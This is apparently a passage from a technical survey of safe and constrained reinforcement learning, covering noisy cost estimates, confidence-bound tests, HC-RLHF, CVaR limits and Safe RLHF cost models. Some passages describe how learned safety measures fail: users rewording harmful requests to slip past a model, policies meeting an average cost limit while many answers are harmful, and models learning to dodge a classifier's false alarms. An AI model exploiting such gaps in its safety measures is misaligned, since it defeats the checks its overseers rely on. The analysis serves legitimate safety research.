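A violation penalty has the form μ·max(0, Ĵ_c − d). Random errors in Ĵ_c don't cancel, because a reading that is too high can increase the penalty but one that is too low can't reduce it below zero. Even a policy within the limit d therefore has a positive penalty on average. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average penalty for a policy exactly at the limit is about 0.4μσ.

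With 1,000 runs per estimate and μ at 5,000, C's average penalty is about 1.1, which is too small to change the choice. With 100 runs, the penalty is about 23, which lowers C's score from 60 to 37. The agent then chooses B, which has almost no penalty because it is so far below the limit. Even with 1,000 runs, a μ above about 89,000 would make B score higher than C. Without noise, μ could be arbitrarily large without changing the choice.

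Noise can also let the agent exceed the limit. With exact measurements, any μ above λ* enforces the limit. Noise puts about half of the readings at the limit below it, where they incur no penalty. The average penalty at the limit then rises at a rate of only about μ/2, so μ must be roughly 2λ* to stop the agent there.

In the example, where λ* is 909, a μ of 1,000 was enough to keep the agent within the limit when costs were exact. With 1,000 runs per estimate, the best mixture of B and E scores 72.5 after a penalty of about 3. E scores 73.8 after a penalty of about 6.2, so the agent chooses E and exceeds the limit. With μ well above 1,818, the agent would instead keep its cost below the limit.

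The multiplier handles random error better while the limit is binding. Each round adds η(Ĵ_c − d) to λ, where Ĵ_c is the measured cost and d is the limit. While λ stays positive, its total change is η times the sum of the measured violations, so if λ also stays bounded, the average measured cost must approach d. Random errors average out but a constant bias b does not, so the average true cost approaches d − b.

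When the limit isn't binding, λ should be zero, but measurement errors keep it above zero on average because it cannot go below zero. If η is 10,000 and λ is zero, a reading 0.01 over the limit raises λ to 100, while a reading 0.01 under the limit leaves it at zero.

Suppose the limit is 0.07, so that E complies and the correct multiplier is zero. If each round uses 1,000 runs of E, λ averages about 27, which is harmless here because the agent keeps E until λ reaches 909. If each round uses only 100 runs, λ averages several hundred while the agent follows E. Sometimes λ passes 909, and the agent switches to B and loses half its reward, even though E already met the limit.

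A standard bound for random walks that cannot go below zero shows that the average λ is at most ησ²/(2g), where g is the distance between the true cost and the limit. A smaller step size η reduces this unwanted penalty, but λ takes longer to respond to a real violation.

The derivative term of the PID controller has a similar fault. It counts only rises in cost, so independent errors give it an average value of 0.56σ even when the true cost is constant. Smoothing the readings first reduces this bias but slows the controller's response.

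### Space Traders

Experiments with Space Traders, a small simulated problem, show how random error affects a thresholded order. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) designed the problem in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must deliver cargo to another planet and return with the payment. It has three options for each trip. The indirect route is slow but always succeeds, pirates stop the agent 10% of the time on the direct route, and the teleporter is instant but fails 15% of the time. Travel times differ between the two trips, and a failure ends the run.

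Three choices on each of two trips make nine deterministic policies.

| Outward trip | Return trip | Probability of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Indirect | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Indirect | Direct | 0.90 | 19.9 |
| Indirect | Teleport | 0.85 | 12.0 |
| Direct | Indirect | 0.90 | 14.5 |
| Direct | Direct | 0.81 | 12.6 |
| Direct | Teleport | 0.765 | 5.5 |
| Teleport | Indirect | 0.85 | 8.5 |
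| Teleport | Direct | 0.765 | 6.7 |
| Teleport | Teleport | 0.7225 | 0 |

The agent must minimise its average time while succeeding at least 88% of the time, which sets a threshold of 0.12 on the probability of failure. The best deterministic policy takes the direct route out and the indirect route back.

Thresholded Q-learning does not find this policy even if every estimate is exact. On the other planet, the agent compares the three return trips. The teleporter's success rate of 0.85 is below the threshold. The direct and indirect routes both pass, so the agent takes the direct route, which is faster. With a direct return, only an indirect outward trip brings the overall probability of success above 0.88. The agent therefore ends up with the indirect–direct policy, which is exactly as safe as the best policy but takes 5.4 units longer.

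Adding the cost so far to the state does not help here, although it would solve the earlier problem with two shortcuts. An agent that has reached the other planet has not failed yet, whichever way it came, and the 10% of direct trips that fail never get there. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that a choice in one state depends on what happens in runs that never visit that state, and Q-learning does not have this information when it chooses an action.

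Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, set out to separate this fault from random error. They ran each method in 20 trials of 20,000 episodes and counted how often the final policy was the best one. In one set of trials, the learning rate stayed at 0.01, so each new outcome moved an estimate 1% of the way towards that outcome. In another, the rate fell steadily to zero so that the estimates settled.

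Another experiment removed local decisions by having the agent commit to one of the nine policies at the start of each episode and estimate the value of each policy as a whole. The table gives the number of trials, out of 20, that ended with the best policy.

| | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Action chosen in each state | 1 | 0 |
| Whole policy chosen at the start | 14 | 20 |

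With noise removed, the ordinary method chose the indirect–direct policy in all 20 trials, as the calculation predicts, so its one success at a constant learning rate was probably luck. The agent that chose whole policies had no local decisions to get wrong, so random error explains its six failures. If the learning rate made no difference, a gap as large as 14 versus 20 successes in 20 trials would occur only about 2% of the time.

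These failures are unsurprising given the size of the noise. At a constant rate of 0.01, an estimate is about as noisy as an average over 199 episodes, however long training lasts. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the standard error is about 0.021. The policy's true success rate is only 0.020 above the threshold, so its estimate will fall below the threshold about one time in six. A policy that succeeds 85% of the time will appear to pass about one time in eight.

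In one trial, the direct–direct policy, which succeeds only 81% of the time, had several lucky runs just before episode 10,000 and again around episode 18,000. Each time, the agent briefly ranked it best. The agent ended the trial with the teleport–indirect policy, which also misses the threshold.

Ding and colleagues explain why a threshold makes small errors so harmful. In ordinary Q-learning, an agent that picks the wrong action because of a small error loses little, since the two actions must have nearly equal values. With a threshold, a small error can decide whether an action passes, and actions on either side of the threshold may differ greatly in time and risk.

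They also tried two ways of giving the ordinary method more information. The first gave the agent a reward of −1 for failing, so that it could account for the risk of the outward trip when choosing how to return. The method then found the best policy in 10 trials at a constant rate and in all 20 at a decaying rate. But when they added an intermediate state that delayed the failure on the direct route, it never found the best policy in 20 trials at a constant rate.

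The second algorithm, MOSS, keeps a running estimate of the results of episodes that never visit the current state. It succeeded in 15 trials with a constant rate and 20 with a decaying rate. Ding and colleagues then swapped the times of the two trips, which made indirect–direct the best policy. MOSS now failed in every trial, and with a decaying rate it chose the same wrong policy all 20 times. Its statistics included episodes with exploratory actions, so they did not describe the policy it was evaluating.

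Choosing whole policies solves both problems in Space Traders but does not scale. With three actions per state, ten states already give 59,049 deterministic policies. Ding and colleagues suggest investigating methods that adjust the whole policy's parameters directly. They also expect both problems to be worse with neural networks, which add approximation error to the estimates.

A strict order would have avoided both problems here. The indirect–indirect policy never fails, so its measured success rate has no random error. That rate is 0.10 above any rival's, a gap of nearly five standard errors at the constant learning rate. The agent can also find this policy one state at a time by taking the safest route on each trip. But the policy takes 22 units of time instead of 14.5.

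An agent that may choose between policies at random can do better than any of the nine. If it follows teleport–indirect in 80% of runs and indirect–indirect in the rest, it succeeds exactly 88% of the time and takes 11.2 units on average. This is the constrained optimum, but it meets the threshold exactly, so the agent will fall short if the estimated success rate is even slightly too high.

The evidence from Space Traders comes from one research group. Ding (2022) reported the first version of the experiments in an honours thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, and Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*. The baseline result agrees with earlier work by Vamplew and others in the group, but no independent team appears to have repeated the experiments.

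Vamplew and Foale (2026) later examined a related problem, in which the agent's preferences apply to the outcome of each run rather than to the average over runs. They argue that the agent then generally has to track the rewards it has received so far, as it does with the two shortcuts, even if it searches over policies directly instead of learning action values.

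## Safety margins, confidence bounds and tests

With a limit of 0.06 and 1,000 runs per policy, an agent that takes its estimates at face value chooses E, which breaks the limit, about 26% of the time. The engineer can make this mistake rarer by comparing the limit with an upper confidence bound on each policy's cost instead of the estimate itself. For a failure probability measured over n runs, a one-sided 95% bound is roughly

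Ĵ_c + 1.645·√(Ĵ_c(1 − Ĵ_c)/n).

The second term is a margin that shrinks as n grows. A policy whose true cost equals the limit passes about 5% of the time, and a more dangerous policy passes less often.

C has a true failure probability of 0.050. Its average estimate clears the bound at about 1,290 runs, but C still fails about half of its tests at that point because half of its estimates are above average. C needs about 5,400 runs to pass 95% of the time. A strict order requires separating A from B, which takes about 109,000 runs of each because the gap is only 0.001. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap a tenth the size would take 100 times as many runs if the results varied equally in both comparisons. They don't, and here it takes about 85 times the 1,290 runs.

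A confidence bound covers random error but not bias. Suppose a simulator omits faults that cause failure in one run in a hundred under every policy. E's estimated failure rate then averages 0.055, which is low enough to pass the confidence test after about 5,600 runs. Further testing makes the engineer more likely to accept E. She needs a second, fixed margin for bias, and must set its size from other evidence, such as a comparison of the simulator with road records. A margin of 0.01 would exactly offset this bias. If she added it when there was no bias, an agent that can mix B and E would lose about 9 units of reward.

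### Slack wide enough for the error

When a lexicographic order ranks policies by noisy safety estimates, it helps to treat larger differences between the estimates as ties. The order has no limit to tighten, and adding the same margin to every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged. Ranking policies by their upper confidence bounds favours the ones with the most test runs.

If every estimate is within ε of the true cost, a slack of 2ε above the lowest estimate is enough to keep the truly safest policy, and the reward it earns, available. That policy has the lowest true cost, J_min, so its estimated cost is at most J_min + ε, and no policy has an estimated cost below J_min − ε.

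The slack can admit policies that are more dangerous than the safest one. The lowest measured cost is at most J_min + ε, so a policy within the 2ε slack has a measured cost of at most J_min + 3ε and a true cost of at most J_min + 4ε.

The matching correction for a limit is to add a margin and accept only policies whose measured cost is at most d − ε. This gives up some reward for safety, whereas slack gives up some safety for reward. No accepted policy then breaks the limit, and every policy with a true cost of at most d − 2ε is accepted. The agent loses at most the difference between the best reward under a limit of d and the best under d − 2ε. With ε at 0.005, C still passes, so an agent that must choose one policy loses nothing. With ε at 0.006, C can fail, and the agent may have to use B and lose 20 units of reward.

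With 1,000 runs per policy, the earlier error bound of 0.018 requires a slack of 0.036, which is more than the true difference between A and C. A rule that needs less slack tests each policy against the one with the lowest reading and treats the two as tied unless the difference is significant at the 5% level. The table shows how often each rule selects each policy, under the same normal approximation as before.

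| Rule | A | B | C | E | Average failure probability | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit 0.06, no margin | 0% | 5% | 69% | 26% | 0.052 | 64 |
| Limit 0.06, 95% bound | 0% | 56% | 42% | 2% | 0.034 | 49 |
| Strict order | 56% | 44% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0.020 | 23 |
| Order with slack 0.036 | 0% | 29% | 61% | 10% | 0.043 | 56 |
| Order with 5% test for ties | 7% | 92% | 1% | under 0.1% | 0.021 | 38 |

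The confidence bound cuts the chance of breaking the limit from 26% to 2% but lowers the reward by 15 units. The test for ties adds 15 units to the strict order's reward, with less than one extra failure in a thousand runs. The fixed slack of 0.036 gives more reward but doubles the failure rate, because it allows for the worst error in every estimate at once.

An agent can also test for ties while it learns. In a bandit problem, the agent chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options and learns only from the results of its own choices. A lexicographic bandit algorithm can treat options as tied on safety until there is enough data to distinguish them, and choose among the tied options by reward.

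This rule is most dangerous at the start, when the agent has the least data. The average difference between E and A does not become significant until each has had about 110 trials, and the difference between C and A takes about 200 trials of each. Until then, the agent tends to choose E for its reward. A limit with an exact 95% bound has the opposite effect, because no policy can pass until it has completed 49 runs without a failure.

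When two options are tied on safety and the agent chooses between them only by reward, it will keep choosing the one with the higher reward. Its safety estimate for the other option will stop improving, so the tie may never break. To find the safest option, the agent has to keep trying every option that might be the safest, including those with low rewards.

### Training for a test on fresh data

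A 95% bound is valid for a policy that the engineer chose before seeing the test results. If she tests a thousand policies that are all barely over the limit, about fifty will pass. She could use a 99.995% bound for each, but with 1,000 runs this rejects any policy with a reading above about 0.037, so it almost always rejects C. It is more efficient to choose a policy using one set of data and then test only that policy on another set, where the ordinary 95% bound is valid.

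Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this idea to language models. They use a reward model to score how helpful a response is and a cost model to score how harmful it is, both trained on human judgements. The engineer chooses a limit τ on the average cost score and an acceptable probability δ of returning a model that breaks it. The method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

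1. Divide the available prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the language model to maximise reward while keeping the mean cost score plus K standard deviations at or below τ. A multiplier enforces this limit.
3. Have the trained model respond to the test prompts, score the responses with the cost model, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean score.
4. Return the model if the bound is at or below τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and let the engineer decide whether to go back to an earlier model.

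For m test responses with standard deviation s, the bound in step 3 is the mean plus t·s/√m, where t comes from Student's t-distribution. With δ = 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts, the margin is only about 0.02 standard deviations.

Chittepu and colleagues use a much larger margin in training. Because training checks the same data repeatedly, they multiply the usual margin for one batch by four and add twice the margin for the final test. With their settings, K is about 0.5 if a batch counts the responses on all four processors, and about 1 if it counts only those on one. Either way, the training margin is at least 24 times as wide as the test requires. This makes a model likely to pass the test, which provides the formal guarantee.

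The method returns a model with an expected cost score above τ with probability at most δ. The proof assumes that the test scores are independent and that their average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for 4,000 responses. A second version, based on Hoeffding's inequality, replaces the normal assumption with known upper and lower bounds on the scores. Both versions assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set, so neither covers users who reword harmful requests to get past the model. The printed algorithm does not subtract τ from the scores before comparing the bound with zero, so it tests the right limit only when τ is zero.

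The guarantee covers the cost model's average score, not the harm that responses cause. If the cost model misses some kind of harm, a language model that causes it can pass the test no matter how much data is used. The score's zero point is also arbitrary. The cost model learns only from differences between the scores of two responses, so adding 5 to every score would fit the human judgements equally well but change which language models pass. Chittepu and colleagues build HC-RLHF on an earlier method, Safe RLHF, but leave out its extra training terms, which push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

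δ limits the probability that an unsafe model passes the test, not the probability that a model that has passed is unsafe. If training only ever produces unsafe models, every model that passes is unsafe, however rarely one does. The guarantee also fails if an engineer keeps retraining until a model passes. At δ = 0.1, if ten models are exactly at the limit and each is tested on fresh prompts, there is about a 65% chance that at least one passes.

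Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples and δ at 0.1. None of the 30 resulting models was unsafe according to the cost model's scores on a large separate set of prompts. Zero failures in 30 runs is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But every candidate passed its safety test, so the experiment supports the wide training margin and gives little evidence about how well the test detects unsafe models.

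In a second experiment, LLaMA3.2-3B was trained once at each of five limits: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. One run per limit is too few to establish a failure rate, but a method without a margin is likely to miss some limits.

GPT-4o-mini also compared responses from the two methods to 100 prompts. For LLaMA3.2-3B, it rated HC-RLHF more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF in 30. On harmlessness, HC-RLHF led by 46 to 29, but a judge with no preference would produce a gap at least this large about 6% of the time. The helpfulness result is surprising because a stricter limit should reduce reward. The two methods may differ in more than the limit, since HC-RLHF also updates the policy with a different algorithm from the usual one.

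### Correcting the cost critic

A test on fresh data checks the finished policy but does not keep the agent within its limit during training. Gao and colleagues found that cost critics tend to underestimate cost, which makes violations more likely. Their remedy, MICE, raises the critic's estimates near states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It stores those states in a memory. When it trains the critic, it adds a cost to each state, which is larger the closer that state is to its ten nearest neighbours in the memory.

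MICE also adjusts the weight on the extra cost, raising it when the critic's estimate is below the cost measured in sampled runs and lowering it when the estimate is above. To prove that the critic converges to the right values, Gao and colleagues multiply the weight by γⁿ, where n is the number of updates. With γ at 0.99, this factor is about 0.37 after 100 updates and below 0.01 after 500. As written, the formula therefore makes the correction fade even if the critic still underestimates cost.

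The extra cost works as a margin. Gao and colleagues prove that after each update the policy's true expected cost is at most d − I plus an allowance for the change in policy, where I is the expected total of the weighted extra cost. With their settings, however, the allowance is about 1,400 times the largest average effect that the new policy's actions have on future cost in any state, so the bound is too loose to give an engineer much practical assurance.

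The experiments are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues trained agents on four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit, using six random seeds, ten million steps and a cost limit of 25. MICE broke the cost limit less than the PID multiplier method and three other methods, with similar or better rewards in most tasks. In the speed-limit tasks, its average cost stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

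They also replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 in every state. Rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than 3 did. A uniform margin is therefore a poor substitute when the error is worst in particular states. Taking the higher of the estimates from two separately trained critics is simpler, but it reduced the underestimation without removing it.

The simulated costs in these tests have no noise, so MICE had to correct only the critic's errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real cost signals may be noisy, and suggest storing a state when its expected total cost is high rather than when a single cost reading is above zero.

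### Bad luck needs a different measure

These corrections all address uncertainty about the expected cost, but even a perfectly measured expected cost can be the same for frequent small harms and rare disasters. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share q of runs, can distinguish them. With q at 5%, the earlier policy that does 1 unit of damage in every run has a CVaR of 1, and the one that does 100 units in one run out of a hundred has a CVaR of 20.

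More data would shrink a margin for estimation error towards zero, but the second policy's CVaR would still be 20. CVaR can replace expected cost in a limit or as the first entry of a lexicographic order, but it adds little when each run is recorded only as a failure or a success. C fails in 5% of runs, so its worst 20% of runs contain every failure, and its CVaR is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. For any policy that fails in less than 20% of runs, the CVaR is the failure probability multiplied by five.

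The training constraint in HC-RLHF multiplies the standard deviation of the cost scores by a factor K, which does not shrink to zero with more data because the batch size is fixed. Training therefore penalises variation in either direction, even when the mean score is known precisely. Once a response scores more than 1/K standard deviations below the mean (one or two standard deviations with these settings), lowering its score further increases the penalty. CVaR avoids this because it counts only the worst outcomes.

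*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) combines a CVaR limit with a learned multiplier λ. Its cost critic estimates the whole distribution of future cost instead of the mean, and the agent maximises reward minus λ times the CVaR. The method updates λ using the CVaR of recent complete runs, so an error in the critic cannot directly make λ too low. It also adds noise when training the reward critics, to keep them from making the same mistakes.

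A CVaR limit still needs a margin, because the tail is harder to estimate than the mean. In a test of 100 runs with q = 5%, the CVaR estimate depends only on the five worst runs. Keswani and colleagues prove that if the critic's estimates of the distribution have a root mean square error of r, the CVaR can be wrong by up to r/√q. This bound is about 4.5r at q = 5% and 10r at q = 1%.

Tests of the method covered ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. Its average cost was within the limit in all ten tasks and was the lowest of the six methods in seven of them, including one tie. In four tasks, it had the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. In a task with a running robot called Ant, it earned a reward of 3,104 at a cost of 3.6, while a PID multiplier method earned 1,823 at a cost of 4.6. It did worse than an ordinary multiplier method in a task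 where a point-shaped robot circles an area, earning 47 at a cost of 19, compared with 70 at a cost of 4.

These averages are weak evidence about rare disasters because they do not show how bad the worst runs were. CVaR is never below the mean, so limiting CVaR to 25 is stricter than limiting expected cost to 25, which could explain the lower averages. Another experiment varied q from 0.2 to 1, where 1 is the same as using the mean. Smaller values gave lower average costs during training, as a stricter limit would. In a driving simulator with random traffic and a limit of 0.1, every method ended above the limit, but the CVaR method had the lowest cost.

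### Staying within the limit while learning

An agent with no data cannot show that any policy is safe, so a guarantee that covers all of training has to start from prior knowledge. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent already knows one policy that is strictly within the limit, along with that policy's cost. For a car, the known policy might be a slow, cautious controller written by hand.

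Before each run, their algorithm proposes a new policy using optimistic estimates of reward, which encourage the agent to explore. It then calculates a pessimistic upper bound U on the new policy's cost. If U is at most d, the agent follows the new policy. Otherwise it follows the known safe policy, whose cost is J_safe, with probability

ψ = (U − d)/(U − J_safe),

and the new policy with probability 1 − ψ. If U is the new policy's true cost, the expected cost of this gamble is ψJ_safe + (1 − ψ)U, which equals d. If the true cost is lower than U, so is the expected cost of the gamble.

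Suppose A is the known safe policy, with a cost of 0.020, and a new policy has an upper bound U of 0.10 on its cost. With a limit of 0.06, ψ is 0.04/0.08, so the agent follows each policy half the time. As it collects data, U falls towards the new policy's true cost, and the agent needs A less often. The guarantee averages over the random choice of policy, so in a run where the agent follows the new policy, the probability of failure may exceed 0.06.

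Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy in training and the final policy meet the limit in this sense. The final policy's shortfall from the best safe one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of episodes. The bound on the shortfall also contains a term proportional to 1/(d − J_safe)², so halving the distance between the safe policy's cost and the limit quadruples that term. The proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions, and allow several rewards and limits.

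If the agent knows a safe policy but not its cost, it first follows that policy until the measured cost is clearly below the limit. This can take a long time. For example, the stopping rule from Li and colleagues requires about 45,000 episodes of A when A is the safe policy, the only limit is 0.06 on the chance of failure at the final step, δ is 0.05 and 100,000 episodes are planned. If the agent knows no safe policy, it has to break the limit while it looks for one, but Li and colleagues prove that the total violation stays below a constant however long training continues.

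*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* pursues the same goal for robots with continuous states and actions. The agent draws a set of models of how the robot might move, each consistent with the data so far, and requires the policy to meet a tightened limit in all of them, rather than calculating one pessimistic bound. To explore, it requires each run to provide enough new information, so a policy that maximises reward needs no change if it is already informative enough. The guarantee assumes a known bound on the error of the initial model and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound.

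The guarantee holds only if at least one sampled model is close to the truth. A 95% chance of this takes about 440 samples if each is close enough with probability e⁻⁵, and about 66,000 if the probability is e⁻¹⁰. The required number therefore grows very quickly with the dimension of the state and the error allowed in the initial model, although far fewer samples were enough in the experiments. The sampled models differ only in how the robot moves. If the cost signal misses some collisions, it misses them in every model, and checking more models does not reveal the error.

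## Safety measures learned from human judgements

Because no instrument measures the harm in a text, engineers who train language models ask people to judge a sample of answers. They then train a network to predict those judgements and use it to score every other answer. In the terms used so far, the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and most methods treat the whole answer as a single action.

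### How comparisons become scores

Raters usually choose between two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into scores by assuming that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability

σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The rater picks the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

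Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe *Safe RLHF* as the first method to combine this kind of learning with a constrained objective. Crowdworkers first label each answer safe or harmful, and an answer counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model C.

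In each pair, let w be the more harmful answer and l the less harmful one. Let s be +1 for an answer with a harmful label and −1 for one with a safe label. The cost model's training minimises the average of

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w·C(w)) − log σ(s_l·C(l)).

The first term fits the ranking. The other two compare each answer with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and harmful, whose cost is zero. This fixes the zero point of the cost scale, which rankings alone do not determine.

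Dai and colleagues then trained the language model with the ordinary multiplier method, which limits the average cost score, and with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. They ran the whole process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of answers to the test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

They also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and judged all of them inferior to the learned multiplier. Theory gives no reason to expect this. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that with a penalty for leaving the reference model, each fixed weight λ has a single best policy:

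π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((R(y) − λC(y))/β).

Here π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. The constrained optimum is this policy at λ*, so a fixed weight of λ* would do as well as a learned one. The seven weights may have missed λ*, which could lie in a gap such as the one between 2 and 5. GPT-4 judged the comparison, so the result also depends on how closely its judgements match the reward and cost models.

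### Wrong labels

Crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study agreed with each other on safety 66.5% of the time. If this figure describes choices between two answers, and raters make independent errors on equally hard pairs, each rater is right about 79% of the time. Even a perfect cost model would then match only about 79% of the test rankings. The cost models from the three rounds matched 74% to 76%, so noise in the labels could explain most of their apparent error. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the annotations approved at least 90% of them, which suggests that many disagreements were close calls.

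In the error model used so far, random mistakes in labels become bias in the safety measure, so they do not simply average out. Suppose that one rater in ten marks a plainly harmful answer as safe. The label terms are then smallest when σ(C) = 0.9, which gives a cost of log 9, or about 2.2. If raters miss a mildly harmful answer and a catastrophic one equally often, both get this same cost, and only the rankings can separate them. More labels of the same kind bring the learned cost closer to 2.2.

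Mistakes that raters share are worse than individual ones. If raters cannot recognise a harm, such as a subtle security hole in code, the cost model learns to score the answer as safe. The safety test of Chittepu and colleagues relies on the same cost model, so it would miss this harm too.

### Scores near the limit

A constraint depends on accurate costs near the limit. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that the Safe RLHF cost model is unreliable there because it learns from rankings. Even if every answer to a prompt is safe, one is still ranked last, and training raises its cost. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero.

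The argument is right about a training objective that counts each label once. Suppose that five safe answers all start with a cost of zero. At that point, each comparison or label contributes a gradient of size ½ to the cost of each answer it involves. For the most harmful of the five, the four comparisons with the other answers push the cost up by a total of 2 and its one label pushes it down by ½, so training raises its cost above zero.

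But the loss that Dai and colleagues published adds two label terms for every comparison. The most harmful answer appears in four pairs, so four label terms push its cost down with a total force of 2, which at first exactly balances the upward push from the comparisons. As the other answers' costs fall, the comparisons push less hard and the net push becomes downward. In this example, no safe answer ever gets a positive cost. Even when each label counts only once, costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 satisfy every ranking and every label, so a flexible enough network could eventually correct the mistake.

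The cost models still make many mistakes. A single model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds labelled 85.8% of test answers correctly. Pandit and colleagues give examples in which the Safe RLHF cost model seems to react to alarming words rather than to meaning. In one example, the model scored an answer as unsafe even though it warned a user that social engineering "is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it".

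Pandit and colleagues train a classifier using only safe and harmful labels, with scores from 0 to 1, and report about 92% agreement with human judgements. An error rate of about 8% is large when the limit is tight. Suppose a language model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and the classifier is wrong about 8% of answers of either kind. It then flags about 9.7% of all answers, and four in five of the flags are false alarms. A perfectly harmless language model would have a measured cost of 0.08 and could meet a limit of 0.05 only by learning to avoid whatever sets off the false alarms.

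The evidence conflicts on which kind of cost model is better. Dai and colleagues found that using a plain safety classifier as the source of the cost improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. Pandit and colleagues used different training data, and their final system also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty.

### Answers unlike the training data

Dai and colleagues collected fresh judgements in each round to keep the cost model up to date as the language model's answers changed. From the second round on, they also recruited researchers to look for prompts that drew harmful answers. The cost model distinguished safe answers from harmful ones with 95.6% accuracy in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Each round had its own cost model and test data, so the drop probably reflects harder cases. The first round's accuracy was a poor predictor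 of accuracy on those cases.

Simulated robots provide a cleaner test because the true cost is known. Li and colleagues, in their work on preference-based constraint inference, compared a cost model that learned only from judgements collected in advance with one that also received new judgements during training. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the true cost averaged 22.7 with the first model and 18.5 with the second. In a pushing task with a limit of 35, the averages were 37.5 and 34.9, but results varied too much between the five runs for this difference to mean much.

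Some constrained methods learn directly from human preferences, without fitting a cost model. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents two such methods and proves that they converge to the global optimum. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that these methods have to run slightly altered policies so that people can compare the results, and that the altered policies may be unsafe. Its algorithm keeps every policy it runs within the harmlessness limits, with high probability. Learning without a cost model removes the errors of a fitted network, but not errors in the human judgements.

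### Safe answers that pay for harmful ones

Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint as C(y) ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give to any prompt. They could not guarantee this with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average of C instead.

When a safety limit applies to the average cost of a model's answers, a safe answer can offset a harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. For example, if a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though one answer is harmful.

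Learned costs make this offsetting worse because they can be negative. A robot that avoids every collision has a cost of zero, which can offset another robot's crash only if the limit is above zero. A language model can offset unsafe answers by making safe answers extremely safe. If the cost model gives a needlessly stern refusal a cost of −10, two such refusals offset four answers with a cost of 5.

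Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe according to the cost model. Training it under that limit did not make it safer.

Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization, charges for each harmful answer separately. It maximises the average of

R(y) − λ·max(0, C(y)),

minus the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. Each round has four steps:

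1. Have the language model answer a batch of prompts, and score each answer with the reward and cost models.
2. For answers with a cost of zero or less, change the language model to increase reward.
3. For the others, change it to increase reward minus λ times cost, and divide the change by 1 + λ.
4. Raise λ in proportion to the batch average of max(0, C), up to a cap.

As λ grows, reward matters less for harmful answers, so the method approaches a thresholded order for each answer but doesn't reach it at any finite λ. The formula above for the best policy, with max(0, C) in place of C, gives every answer a positive probability if the reference model does, however harmful the answer is.

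The remedy is also more sensitive to random error in the scores. If every answer has a true cost of −1 and the cost model errs by +3 or −3 with equal chance, the average score is still −1, so the average limit works correctly. But half the answers score 2, so the average of max(0, C) is 1 although nothing is harmful. λ can never fall under this rule, so it climbs to its cap. Underestimating a cost is worse for safety, because a harmful answer that scores just below zero escapes the penalty and training makes it more helpful.

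The table shows the share of safe answers from two language models after training with three methods. SACPO trains a model for helpfulness and safety in separate stages, without reinforcement learning.

| Method | Alpaca-7B, cost model | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B, cost model | Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.0% | 23.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
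| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Rectified Policy Optimization | 96.1% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% |

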